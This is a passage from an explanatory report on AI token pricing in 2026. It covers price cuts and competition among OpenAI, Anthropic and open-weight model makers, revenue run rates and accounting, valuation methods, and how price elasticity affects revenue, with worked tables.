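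Judging by these dates, OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be responding to each other, and Woolf interprets them that way. OpenAI set the cached rate for GPT-6.1 Sol at 5% of the input rate, the same proportion Anthropic had introduced with Opus 5.5 a week earlier. Yet Woolf doubts that this rivalry alone could produce an 80% cut, and attributes much of the pressure to other competitors, including the makers of open-weight models.

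### Open-weight models and easy switching

When a developer publishes a model's files, any company with suitable chips can sell access to it. These hosts all offer the same model, so they compete on price and speed, which pushes the price down towards the cost of the computing. Unlike the hosts, OpenAI and Anthropic have to earn back the cost of training, but they can't charge much more than the hosts do for work that the open model handles equally well.

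DeepSeek had an especially strong effect on the cheap end of the market. In April 2026 it released V4 Flash, priced per million tokens at $0.14 for input, $0.28 for output and $0.0028 for cached input. At those rates the agent step in the table costs about an eighth of a cent. Luna's price was about 16 times as high at its June launch and about three times as high after the July cut, and GPT-6 Luna costs about 1.6 times as much. By late September OpenAI's small model was cheaper than several Chinese models on some list prices, as these figures from Franzen show.

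| Model | Developer | Input per million | Output per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Xiaomi | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | DeepSeek | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, peak | DeepSeek | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, off-peak | DeepSeek | $0.66 | $1.98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, peak | DeepSeek | $1.32 | $3.96 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | $2.00 | $6.00 |
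| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $10.00 |

DeepSeek raised its own prices over the same months. V4.1 Flash costs more than twice as much for output as the April version did, and DeepSeek doubles its rates at busy hours. This suggests that it was short of chip capacity at peak times and couldn't keep its April price as demand grew.

It's harder to say how many customers open-weight models have taken. Vercel's data show them gaining share from the American companies, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI和Anthropic开打“价格战”，同日推出“廉价模型”* (2026), a Chinese news report. But Roytburg reported in September that only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp use open-weight or Chinese models. Vercel's customers are developers, while many of the ordinary companies on Ramp would need approval from their lawyers or security staff to send data to a new supplier.

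Chinese models could put strong pressure on prices even with a small share of customers, since OpenAI may have cut Luna's price to stop customers from leaving. Still, the 3.6% figure is evidence that they did not drive every cut in 2026. Competition from Chinese models fits the Luna cut well, but rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic better fits the cuts to Sol, Opus and cached input, because those models do harder work and compete mainly with each other.

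Switching to another model is technically very easy for customers. Woolf points out that a programmer can try a different model by changing a setting in a coding tool, or one line of text in a program that uses OpenRouter. Woolf also argues that since agents took off in November 2025, developers have struggled to tell competing models apart except by feel.

In 2025, however, developers often stayed with closed models, whose makers keep the model files private, even when open models were cheaper. Nagle and Yue (2025) compared the two using OpenRouter's data in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. Open models cost 84% less on average, weighted by use, and typically caught up with the best closed models on benchmarks within three to six months. Closed models still handled 80% of the tokens and received more than 95% of the revenue. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers across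 the whole market would have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching whenever an open model was both better and cheaper.

Nagle and Yue suggest switching costs, brand trust and reluctance to use foreign models as possible reasons, but they couldn't separate these in the data. A simpler explanation is that benchmarks miss things customers care about, such as reliability on long tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that they compared only price and test scores. Their sample also covered just under 1% of the market. If even OpenRouter's users were this slow to switch, the average company was probably slower. This loyalty is worth a lot to OpenAI and Anthropic, and it would explain why Anthropic could charge businesses on Ramp nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI. Kharazian told Roytburg that Anthropic probably has some pricing power but that its advantage is shrinking.

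### Trading down to cheaper models

Customers can also lower their bills by giving work to a cheaper model from the same supplier. Many do this through routing, in which software sends each step of a job to the cheapest model that can handle it. OpenAI recommends routing and suggests that Sol could plan a coding task and settle the uncertain parts, and Luna could then make the changes and run the tests.

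Using a cheaper model for some steps can greatly reduce the cost of a job. A job of 40 agent steps, each the same size as the one in the price table, costs $1.18 if GPT-6.1 Sol does every step. If Sol does the first ten steps and GPT-6 Luna does the other thirty, the job costs about 36 cents, or 69% less. That includes an extra cent because Luna can't use Sol's cache and has to process the history once without it. OpenAI's revenue from the job also falls by 69%.

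The price cuts on small models made routing more attractive. PYMNTS calculated that the July cut raised the price ratio between OpenAI's most expensive and cheapest models from 5-to-1 to 25-to-1. The ratio has been 100-to-1 since Astra and GPT-6 Luna launched in September. Managers have much more reason to consider which model they use now than in June, when the choice could change the bill fivefold at most.

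OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* also shows startups how to save money by choosing models more carefully. OpenAI has reason to help customers spend less, because a customer who wants a cheap model for routine steps can get one from DeepSeek, and then OpenAI earns nothing from those steps. Moving simple work to Luna also frees chips for customers who will pay for Sol or Astra.

Many employers now choose AI models for their staff. In the spring of 2026 some companies were still urging employees to use as many tokens as possible, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that an engineer earning $500,000 should use $250,000 of tokens a year. Amazon and Meta scrapped their internal leaderboards of token use in May, and Microsoft cancelled Claude Code subscriptions. Kharazian told Roytburg that by September companies were setting defaults that steer employees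 away from the most advanced models and towards mid-priced ones such as Terra and Sonnet. Most people keep the default, which is the model a tool uses unless they pick another.

In Ramp's data, the share of tokens going to frontier models, the most advanced ones, fell from 53% to 45% during August. If the other models were free, this shift would have lowered the average price by the same proportion, about 15%. The other models do cost something, so the actual effect was smaller, about 8% if frontier tokens cost three times as much as the rest.

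The actual fall was much larger. Between 1 August and early September, OpenAI's effective price on Ramp fell 38% and Anthropic's 22%, which implies a drop of around 30% in their combined price. The move away from frontier models therefore explains at most about half of the fall, and probably closer to a quarter. The rest came from list-price cuts, caching and changes that the frontier share doesn't capture, such as a customer moving from Terra to Luna or from Anthropic to OpenAI. The split matters for the companies' profits because a customer who moves to a cheaper model also costs less to serve, while a price cut on the same model doesn't lower the cost of serving it.

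### Why the expected price rises did not happen

Early in 2026 some people in the industry expected prices to rise. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* compared AI companies to Uber and Amazon, which attracted customers with prices that investors subsidised and later charged enough to make a profit. OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money and planned to go public, and public shareholders would want profits. May Habib, chief executive of the AI company Writer, told Axios that the companies would raise prices after listing "because they have to".

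For a few months the evidence pointed to rising prices. OpenAI doubled its API prices with GPT-5.5 in April, according to Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026). Anthropic kept the same list price for Claude Opus 4.7, but the model used so many more tokens that a task cost 30–40% more than with Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*. A price increase for Sonnet 5 was also already scheduled. But five months after doubling its prices, OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, less than it had charged before GPT-5.5.

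The comparison with Uber was the weak point in the argument. When a ride company runs out of investors' cash and leaves the market, the survivor can raise its fares. An open-weight model stays available after its developer goes bankrupt or loses interest, because other companies have the files and can sell access for little more than the cost of computing. As long as an open-weight model is good enough for a job, it limits what anyone can charge for that job.

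The share sales also pushed prices down, although Axios had expected them to push prices up. 凤凰网 says that Anthropic is widening its customer base ahead of its listing and that OpenAI is counting on lower prices to revive growth after a slow start to the year. Both companies were about to ask investors to pay for future sales, so losing customers to a rival would have hurt them more than a thin margin. Buyers had also become less patient with high prices. Constellation Research, in *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra*, took the July cuts as a sign that AI companies had realized businesses would not tolerate inflated token costs.

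The forecast of higher prices may still prove partly right. Chip rents have been rising, and Google scheduled an increase for two Gemini 4 models on 1 December. It also plans to double the input price of its Flash models to $1.50 on 1 January 2027. Anthropic scheduled a similar increase for Sonnet 5 but dropped it three weeks before it was due. OpenAI scheduled a 25% rise for GPT-5.6 in November, but by then it was already selling GPT-6 Sol for half the discounted price, so customers could avoid the increase by switching models.

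## How do investors value an AI company from its token sales?

Investors in OpenAI or Anthropic are paying mostly for profits that are years away. They estimate those profits by taking the company's current revenue, forecasting its growth, and guessing how much of the later revenue will be left after costs. Token prices affect all of these numbers. Anthropic is the better example because it published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November, while OpenAI filed a confidential draft in June.

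### Run-rate revenue

Run-rate revenue, also called annualised revenue, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Fast-growing companies prefer it to the revenue of the past twelve months, which includes months when they were much smaller. The result depends on which period the company scales up. Suppose sales grow 10% a month and reach $1 billion in the latest month:

| Period | Revenue in the period | Multiplied by | Yearly figure |
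|---|---|---|---|
| Last twelve months | $7.5 billion | 1 | $7.5 billion |
| Last quarter | $2.74 billion | 4 | $10.9 billion |
| Last month | $1.0 billion | 12 | $12.0 billion |
| Last day | $35 million | 365 | $12.8 billion |

When sales are growing, a shorter period gives a higher figure. A single day is also the least reliable basis, because one very large job can distort it and businesses use AI less at weekends.

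Companies typically multiply the latest month's revenue by 12, according to Willison. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage revenue by 13 and adds its monthly subscription revenue multiplied by 12. Reuters Breakingviews described this formula in May, citing an unnamed source, in a passage Willison quotes. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the formula is also in the prospectus. Using 28 days is sensible because any 28 days contain four of each weekday and 13 such periods make 364 days, so weekends and the uneven length of months don't distort the figure.

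Anthropic's reported run rates roughly match its quarterly results. It said its run rate passed $47 billion in May 2026, and its second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, multiplied by four, is about $46 billion. Bloomberg reported a run rate of $65 billion at the end of July, and four times the third quarter's $17.0 billion is about $68 billion. But these run rates are far above Anthropic's revenue in any actual year. It took in about $35 billion in the twelve months to September.

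The formula assumes that the last four weeks of sales will repeat 13 times, but little of that is guaranteed. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, according to Sacra, a private-company research firm. That is less than eleven weeks of sales at the third-quarter rate.

A run rate also lags price cuts. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 at lower prices on 22 September. A run rate calculated on 30 September would have covered 19 days at the old prices and nine at the new ones, so it would have overstated future revenue from the same usage.

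Anthropic had not yet filled in the space for its 31 October run rate in the amended prospectus, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Sacra estimates the run rate at $80 billion.

Less is known about OpenAI's method. Its co-founder Greg Brockman told staff in August that the run rate had reached $40 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). That fits its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the two companies annualise recent sales in roughly similar ways, though no accounting rule requires them to. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that some companies annualise bookings (contracts signed) and also call the result a run rate.

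### Gross and net revenue

Anthropic counts the full price of cloud-marketplace sales as revenue (gross accounting), while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales (net accounting).

The choice depends on whether the company is the principal, which controls the product and is responsible for delivering it, or an agent in someone else's sale. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different answers, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

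A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net accounting would lower its revenue by only 6–10%. That would reduce Anthropic's $65 billion to $58–61 billion, still well ahead of OpenAI's $40 billion. Cloud partners handled about 48% of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026, so they probably keep 13 to 21 cents of each dollar of those sales. OpenAI keeps far less on sales through Microsoft, so most of the fivefold gap in what the two companies report for the same sale comes from their different deals with partners rather than from accounting.

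Gross accounting also changes the gross margin. Take a $100 sale through a cloud partner that keeps $15, with $50 of computing costs:

| | Gross accounting | Net accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $85 |
| Cost of computing | $50 | $50 |
| Gross profit | $50 | $35 |
| Gross margin | 50% | 41% |
| Partner's fee, as a sales cost | $15 | none |
| Left over | $35 | $35 |

Under gross accounting, Anthropic subtracts the partner's fee after calculating gross margin, which makes both its revenue and its gross margin look better. The $35 left over is the same under either method. The difference therefore matters to an investor who compares Anthropic's revenue or gross margin with OpenAI's, but not to one who values Anthropic on its cash flow.

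### Revenue multiples

A revenue multiple is a company's valuation divided by its yearly revenue. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, which was 20.5 times its $47 billion run rate. That multiple is only as good as the revenue figure underneath it:

| Yearly revenue | Amount | Multiple at $965 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve months to March 2026 | $8.9 billion | 108 |
| First quarter of 2026 × 4 | $18.9 billion | 51 |
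| Run rate in May | $47 billion | 20.5 |
| Run rate in May, net of partners' fees | $42–44 billion | 22–23 |

*The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (Rolfes, 2026), a June research note, also excludes sales linked to Amazon and Google, which are both investors in Anthropic. That leaves $25–35 billion in sales, or a multiple of 28 to 39. The adjustment is harsh, since much of the Claude usage those companies sell goes to ordinary businesses that buy it through their cloud accounts.

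For comparison, Apple was worth $4.49 trillion in August on revenue of $416 billion, according to Fortune (2026). That is about 11 times revenue, and Apple kept 27 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit. Investors paid nearly twice as much for a dollar of Anthropic's revenue, though Anthropic was making little or no profit, because they expected its revenue to grow very fast. If the valuation stays the same while revenue doubles, the multiple halves. By the end of July, revenue growth had already reduced the multiple on Anthropic's $965 billion valuation to 15 times its run rate.

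Internet companies were also valued at about 20 times sales shortly before the dot-com crash. In October 1999, the 199 that Morgan Stanley's Mary Meeker tracked were worth $450 billion on sales of $21 billion, or 21 times sales, according to Fortune (2026). As a group, they had as much revenue relative to their price as Anthropic did in May. This weakens the usual defense of AI valuations, also reported by Fortune, that leading AI companies already have substantial revenue while some dot-com companies listed on user numbers alone. Growth is a better defense, since Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in about five months.

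Much of that growth came from existing customers. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much. Rolfes had estimated 140% in June. No group of customers can multiply its spending by nine for many years in a row, so this figure is a better guide to revenue in 2026 than in 2030.

### What the price assumes about growth and margins

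Investors can also work backwards from the price to the profits that would justify it. They use discounted cash flow, a method that adds up the cash a company is expected to produce and counts later cash for less. Free cash flow is the money left after operating costs, taxes and investment. To an investor who wants a return of 12% a year, $1.12 next year is worth $1 today. For a company valued in 2026 on forecasts to 2030, the formula is:

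value = cash flows to 2030, discounted + [F × (1 + g) / (r − g)] / (1 + r)⁴

Here F is free cash flow in 2030, r is the return investors want, and g is the yearly growth in cash flow after 2030. Rolfes set r at 12% and g at 3%, and found that a value of $965 billion requires $120–135 billion of free cash flow in 2030. At the middle of that range, the part of the formula that covers the years after 2030 comes to about $927 billion. So nearly all of Anthropic's value in May depended on how much cash it would produce in 2030 and later.

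Rolfes then converted cash flow into revenue. If Anthropic's gross margin is 40–50%, it might turn 30–35% of revenue into free cash flow, so it needs revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030. From $50 billion, that means growing 62–73% a year for four years, which Rolfes says no software company has managed at this size. Other assumptions give very different values:

| Scenario | Gross margin | Revenue in 2030 | Value today |
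|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | under 35% | $150–200 billion | $180–290 billion |
| Base | 40–50% | $250–350 billion | $550–875 billion |
| Needed for the May price | 40–50% | $345–450 billion | $965 billion |
| Bull | 55% or more | $400–500 billion | $1.15–1.65 trillion |

The May price was above Rolfes's whole base range, so investors were counting on more than the analyst thought likely. Anthropic is now on track to beat the near-term part of the forecast, which put 2026 revenue at $35–44 billion. The company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months, and if the fourth quarter matches the third, the year will end above $50 billion.

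Forecast revenue for 2030 is the number of tokens sold multiplied by the effective price per token. If the price turns out 10% lower than investors assumed, but the number of tokens and the margin match the forecast, the company is worth about 10% less.

The price has also risen since May. Anthropic has not set a price for its shares, but investors and the press have discussed valuations of $1.5–2 trillion, or 22 to 29 times its annualised third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. Cape Fear Advisors, a financial newsletter, calculated how much of a $2 trillion valuation depends on growth. At the multiples of Alphabet and Meta on 26 October, 8.4 and 6.7 times revenue, Anthropic would be worth roughly $450–570 billion. The other 71–77% of the valuation depends on revenue that Anthropic doesn't have yet. The same calculation gives 56–65% for Facebook when it listed in 2012 and at most 19% for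 Google in 2004.

The newsletter also estimated what an investor who bought Anthropic shares at a $2 trillion valuation would earn over ten years if, after next year, the company grew as fast as Alphabet did in its best decade. If next year's revenue is $82 billion, the investor would earn 2.2–4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% on American government bonds. If revenue is $193 billion, the investor would earn 11.4–13.9% a year.

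Both figures look like extremes. Revenue over the next four quarters would total $193 billion if it kept growing at the third quarter's rate of 47% a quarter. It would total $82 billion if the growth rate fell by two-thirds every quarter, to 15%, then 5%, then under 2%. Anthropic was already earning at nearly that annual pace in October if Sacra's estimate of an $80 billion run rate is right. That estimate implies growth of about 22% a quarter since the summer, which would bring in roughly $115 billion over the next four quarters if it continued.

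### Total addressable market

The total addressable market is the yearly revenue available if every plausible customer bought the product. Investors use it to check whether the market is large enough to support a forecast like $345–450 billion. Some analysts estimate it by multiplying the number of tokens they expect the world to use by a price, while others start from the wages or software budgets that AI might replace.

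Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) gives a widely used forecast of token use. The bank simulated AI agents doing common jobs, such as booking travel and answering call-centre calls, and counted the tokens they used. It forecasts 120 quadrillion tokens a month by 2030, 24 times as many as in 2026. That is 1.44 million trillion tokens a year (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion).

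Goldman Sachs published no price with its token forecast. The average price on the Silicon Data index peaked at $2.07 per million tokens in late May, days after the forecast came out. At that price, the forecast tokens would be worth about $3.0 trillion a year, and at $1 per million they would be worth $1.4 trillion.

The higher price is hard to reconcile with the bank's own account of costs. Jim Schneider, the analyst behind the forecast, said that chipmakers were cutting the cost of serving a token by 60–70% a year. At that rate, tokens that cost $1 per million to serve in 2026 would cost 1–3 cents in 2030. AI companies could charge $2.07 only if they kept almost all of the savings, which the price war of 2026 makes very unlikely. However, costs may start to fall more slowly, and customers may keep moving to larger models that cost more to run.

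Many of these tokens will also never be sold, because the forecast covers everything that models process, including chatbot answers that replace web searches and agents that run in the background on people's phones. Advertising, flat subscription fees or phone sales will pay for much of this use, and some of it will earn nothing.

Schneider said that agents would multiply consumer token use 12-fold, and that adding businesses brings the total to 120 quadrillion tokens. If the 12-fold consumer increase and the 24-fold overall increase start from the same base, consumers account for about half of the tokens. The table shows what the market is worth if customers pay per token for all of the tokens or for only half. The lowest price in the table is close to what American businesses on Ramp were paying in November 2026.

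| Price per million tokens | All tokens sold | Half sold |
|---|---|---|
| $2.07 | $2.98 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| $1.00 | $1.44 trillion | $0.72 trillion |
| $0.50 | $0.72 trillion | $0.36 trillion |

In the last cell, worldwide metered sales are $360 billion, about what Anthropic alone would need in 2030 to justify its May valuation. The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because it keeps the number of tokens fixed although lower prices would probably lead people to use more.

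Even current token use is uncertain. Goldman Sachs' forecast implies about 5 quadrillion tokens a month in 2026. I/O Fund, an investment research site, estimates about 370 trillion a day, or 11 quadrillion a month. Economists studying OpenRouter estimated that its 380 trillion tokens were 2% of the monthly total, which implies 19 quadrillion.

The I/O Fund figure allows a rough test of the method. At $2.07 per million, the tokens would be worth about $280 billion a year, but OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue at an annual rate of about $108 billion in the third quarter. Google and many smaller companies sell tokens too, but probably not enough to make up the $170 billion difference. Multiplying all tokens by a market price therefore seems to overstate even today's market.

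Anthropic used wages to estimate the size of its market. In August it told investors that its market was worth $30 trillion, according to Fortune. In its prospectus it says that knowledge workers, people who mainly work with information, produced more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025, which it defines in a note on method as their wages worldwide. Anthropic gave only this total, although Cape Fear Advisors points out that a prospectus normally narrows such a total to the part the company can serve and then to the part it can win.

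Estimating revenue from wages takes several more assumptions. Goldman Sachs expects 12% of knowledge workers to be using agents in 2030, and 12% of $40 trillion in wages is $4.8 trillion. If agents do a quarter of those people's work, worth $1.2 trillion in wages, and employers pay AI companies 20 cents for each dollar's worth, the whole industry's revenue is $240 billion. The quarter and the 20 cents are guesses, and doubling either one doubles the revenue estimate.

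The 20 cents depends on the price of tokens. If an agent uses 10 million tokens at $1 per million to do $50 of work, the employer pays $10, or 20 cents per dollar of work. If the token price halves, the employer pays $5. The worker's wage is still $50, so the $40 trillion doesn't change, but the AI company earns half as much from the task and the employer keeps the other $5.

Wages are best understood as an upper limit on what employers will pay for AI, and competition between AI companies determines how far below that limit the price falls. The limit already matters in some jobs. In one case Goldman Sachs found, the model for a voice agent that talks to customers in real time cost more than a person doing the same job.

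### The token data that investors don't have

Strauss and O'Reilly, who run the AI Disclosures Project, want the SEC to make Anthropic publish more before it lists. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) notes that the prospectus doesn't give the number of tokens processed, the revenue and cost per token, or how much of Anthropic's contracted computing capacity is already in use.

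One model for reporting token sales is the oil and gas industry, where the SEC requires producers to report how much they produce, the average price they receive and their average production cost, all under common definitions. AI companies would need a common definition of a token, because models split text differently and the same document can count as more tokens at one company than at another.

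Without the number of tokens, outsiders can't calculate Anthropic's effective price, so they can't tell how much of its growth came from selling more and how much from charging more or less. Revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third. Treating all of it as token revenue, many combinations fit:

| Change in tokens sold | Change in effective price |
|---|---|
| +25% | +17% |
| +50% | −2% |
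| +100% | −27% |
| +200% | −51% |

An investor would forecast 2027 very differently from the first row, where customers are accepting higher prices, than from the last, where Anthropic needs enormous growth in usage just to keep revenue rising. Anthropic estimated that price reductions lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to Sacra, but without token counts nobody outside the company can check this figure or see how much customers saved through caching and cheaper models.

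Outsiders can roughly estimate how many tokens an AI company sold by dividing its revenue by a price taken from other companies' data. Anthropic's usage revenue in the third quarter was about $13.2 billion, and its customers on Ramp were paying 90 cents per million tokens in early September. At that price, Anthropic would have sold 14.7 quadrillion tokens. But Ramp's customers are American businesses and may not be typical. If the true average price was 70 cents, Anthropic sold 19 quadrillion tokens, and if it was $1.20, it sold 11 quadrillion.

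Strauss and O'Reilly also want figures for each cloud partner. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it earns through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or how much it pays each of them, so investors can't work out its net revenue. They have to rely on estimates like the 6–10% that an unnamed source gave Axios.

Tokens vary far more in price than barrels of oil do, which limits the comparison. OpenAI charges 100 times as much for an output token of GPT-6.1 Sol as for a cached input token. If Anthropic published only its total token sales and average price, investors couldn't tell whether a drop in the average came from price cuts or from more caching. They would need separate figures for new input, cached input and output, ideally for each model.

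## What does a price cut do to revenue?

A price cut applies to every token a company already sells, so it lowers revenue unless customers buy enough extra tokens to make up the difference. The number needed is easy to calculate, but the number customers will buy is harder to predict because it depends on how strongly they respond to price and how fast their usage would have grown anyway.

### Break-even volume

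If the price falls by a share d, each token brings in only 1 − d of what it did before. To keep revenue level, the number of tokens sold has to grow by this factor:

break-even growth in tokens = 1 / (1 − d)

Ramp's customers paid 48% less per token in October 2026 than in late February, so the sellers needed 1 / 0.52 = 1.92 times the tokens to earn the same from them. The requirement climbs steeply for deeper cuts:

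| Fall in price | Example from 2026 | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-5.6 Terra, July | 1.25 times |
| 48% | Ramp's index, February to October | 1.92 times |
| 54% | Silicon Data's index, May to October | 2.17 times |
| 80% | GPT-5.6 Luna, July | 5 times |
| 90% | Luna's input price, June to September | 10 times |

Usage sometimes grows almost exactly enough to offset a lower price. In the latest four-week comparison in EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), OpenRouter's customers used 39% more tokens and spent the same amount, which means the average price fell about 28%.

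The seller also needs enough chips to serve the extra tokens. *A Techno-Economic Framework for Cost Modeling and Revenue Opportunities* (Gemmi, Polese and Melodia, 2026) models phone companies that rent out spare chips for AI work. They have a fixed number of chips, so they can sell more tokens only by getting more out of each one. When prices fall faster than efficiency improves, revenue in the model declines from the first week. OpenAI and Anthropic can rent more chips, but that takes time and money.

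### Price elasticity and underlying growth

Price elasticity of demand, written e, is the percentage rise in quantity bought for each 1% fall in price. If e is the same at every price, the number of tokens sold is A × price^(−e), where A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as the number of customers and the quality of the models. Revenue is price times tokens, or A × price^(1−e). If A grows by a share g over the period, which we can call underlying growth, then:

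new revenue / old revenue = (1 + g) × (new price / old price)^(1−e)

With no underlying growth and a 48% fall in price, an elasticity of 1.1 gives 0.52^(−0.1) = 1.07, so revenue rises 7%. An elasticity of 0.8 gives 0.52^0.2 = 0.88, so revenue falls 12%. At an elasticity of 1, the extra tokens sold offset the lower price and revenue stays the same. Economists call demand elastic when elasticity is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1.

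Underlying growth can easily hide a price cut that lost money:

| Revenue after a 48% price fall (before = 1) | g = 0 | g = 50% | g = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1.1 | 1.07 | 1.60 | 2.14 |
| e = 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| e = 0.8 | 0.88 | 1.32 | 1.75 |

In the bottom right cell, revenue rises 75%, but it would have doubled without the price cut. A company could present the 75% rise as proof that cheaper tokens increase revenue.

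*Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose elasticity is exactly 1. The bank has approved $2 million for AI contract review when its supplier cuts token prices by 90%. It still spends $2 million, because the head of operations would struggle to persuade the finance chief to raise the budget for a product that has become cheaper. The bank can review ten times as many contracts, so the supplier sells it ten times as many tokens for the same revenue. By contrast, elasticity could be well above 1 for a developer who, once tokens are nearly free, builds agents that call a model hundreds of times per task. Demirer and colleagues estimate that short-run elasticity across customers is just above 1, which would make a price cut roughly neutral for revenue.

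Dividing the percentage change in quantity by the percentage change in price gives an accurate elasticity only for small price changes, and token prices have changed by far more than that. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) says that if the price of bread halves, a shopper who buys twice as many loaves has an elasticity of 1 and a shopper who buys 25% more has an elasticity of 0.5. The first figure is right, but the second comes from dividing 25% by 50%, a method that would give the first shopper an elasticity of 2. The formula above gives 0.32 for the second shopper. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a paper about cryptocurrency mining that doubles as AI computing, defines elasticity only for small price changes.

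Elasticity may also fall as tokens get cheaper. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, use a straight-line demand curve, in which the price a company can charge falls by a fixed amount for each extra token it sells. Suppose nobody buys at $10 per million tokens, and each $1 off the price sells another billion tokens:

| Price per million | Tokens sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
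| $8 | 2 billion | $16,000 |
| $6 | 4 billion | $24,000 |
| $4 | 6 billion | $24,000 |
| $2 | 8 billion | $16,000 |

Along a fixed demand line, cutting the price from $8 to $6 per million tokens raises revenue by half, but cutting it from $4 to $2 reduces revenue by a third. In the Hao and Merrill model, a better LLM shifts the demand line outwards, because each customer needs a minimum quality before the LLM is useful. If the improvement raises the price at which customers stop buying to $14, this underlying growth lets the company sell 12 billion tokens at $2 and earn $24,000 again. An elasticity measured while tokens were expensive could therefore be too high for a 2030 forecast, unless better models keep creating new uses.

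Past sales alone can't separate the effect of a price cut from growth in usage that would have happened anyway. If tokens sold triple while the price falls 48%, revenue rises 56%. Those figures fit an elasticity of 1.1 with underlying growth of 46%, but they also fit an elasticity of 0.8 with underlying growth of 78%. If the price falls another 48%, the response to price would raise revenue 7% in the first case and lower it 12% in the second. Some calculations attribute the whole rise in tokens to the price, as Tunguz does in arriving at an elasticity of 4.3 for Ramp's customers. This overstates the response whenever usage would have grown anyway.

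### How a forecast goes wrong

Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year, and an analyst forecasts revenue of $150 billion because they expect it to sell three times as many tokens at the same price. The company does sell three times as many tokens, but the price halves, so it earns $75 billion. Revenue has grown 50%, which is good for a company of that size, but the forecast was double the actual figure.

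The error is larger in the valuation if investors also change the revenue multiple:

| | Revenue | Multiple | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | $150 billion | 20 | $3.0 trillion |
| Price halves, multiple unchanged | $75 billion | 20 | $1.5 trillion |
| Price halves, multiple falls | $75 billion | 12 | $0.9 trillion |

Investors pay high multiples for fast growth, so they would probably not pay 20 times revenue for a company that grew 50% when they had expected 200%. They might also expect more price cuts. Halving the price halves the valuation, and the lower multiple then reduces the remainder by 40%.

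The $75 billion figure assumes that the lower price brought in no extra customers or tokens beyond the threefold increase. If the analyst's threefold increase was what would have happened at a constant price, a lower price should raise it:

| Elasticity | Tokens sold (before = 1) | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | $75 billion |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | $106 billion |
| 0.8 | 5.2 | $131 billion |
| 1 | 6.0 | $150 billion |
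| 1.1 | 6.4 | $161 billion |

Analysts can arrive at the seemingly extreme case in the first row without believing that customers ignore prices. Token use grew while prices fell, so its past growth rate already includes the response to cheaper tokens. An analyst who extends that trend to 2030, for example, and multiplies the result by the 2026 price counts the extra use that future price cuts would bring but not the lower revenue per token.

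A price forecast that includes a decline can still be too high if prices fall faster than expected. If an analyst assumes that prices will fall 30% a year and they fall 40%, the actual price after four years will be only 54% of the forecast (0.6⁴ / 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.54). Such errors matter a lot for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose valuations rest mostly on revenue in 2030 and later.

### Why revenue can stall before it recovers

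A price cut immediately lowers what metered customers pay per request, but new uses take longer to appear. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how lower prices attract work that wasn't worth doing before. If checking an invoice saves a company 10 cents and costs 15 cents in tokens, the company won't automate it, but at 7 cents it might. Someone still has to notice the opportunity, build and test the software, and get the budget approved.

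Suppose a company with $1 billion in monthly revenue halves its price, and its customers' long-run price elasticity is 1.2. They will eventually buy 2.3 times as many tokens, and revenue will settle about 15% above its old level. Each month, the number of tokens they buy rises by a fifth of the remaining gap to its long-run level.

| Time | Tokens (before = 1) | Revenue that month | Run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
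| Before the cut | 1.00 | $1.00 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Just after the cut | 1.00 | $0.50 billion | $6.0 billion |
| 3 months later | 1.63 | $0.82 billion | $9.8 billion |
| 6 months later | 1.96 | $0.98 billion | $11.7 billion |
| 12 months later | 2.21 | $1.10 billion | $13.2 billion |

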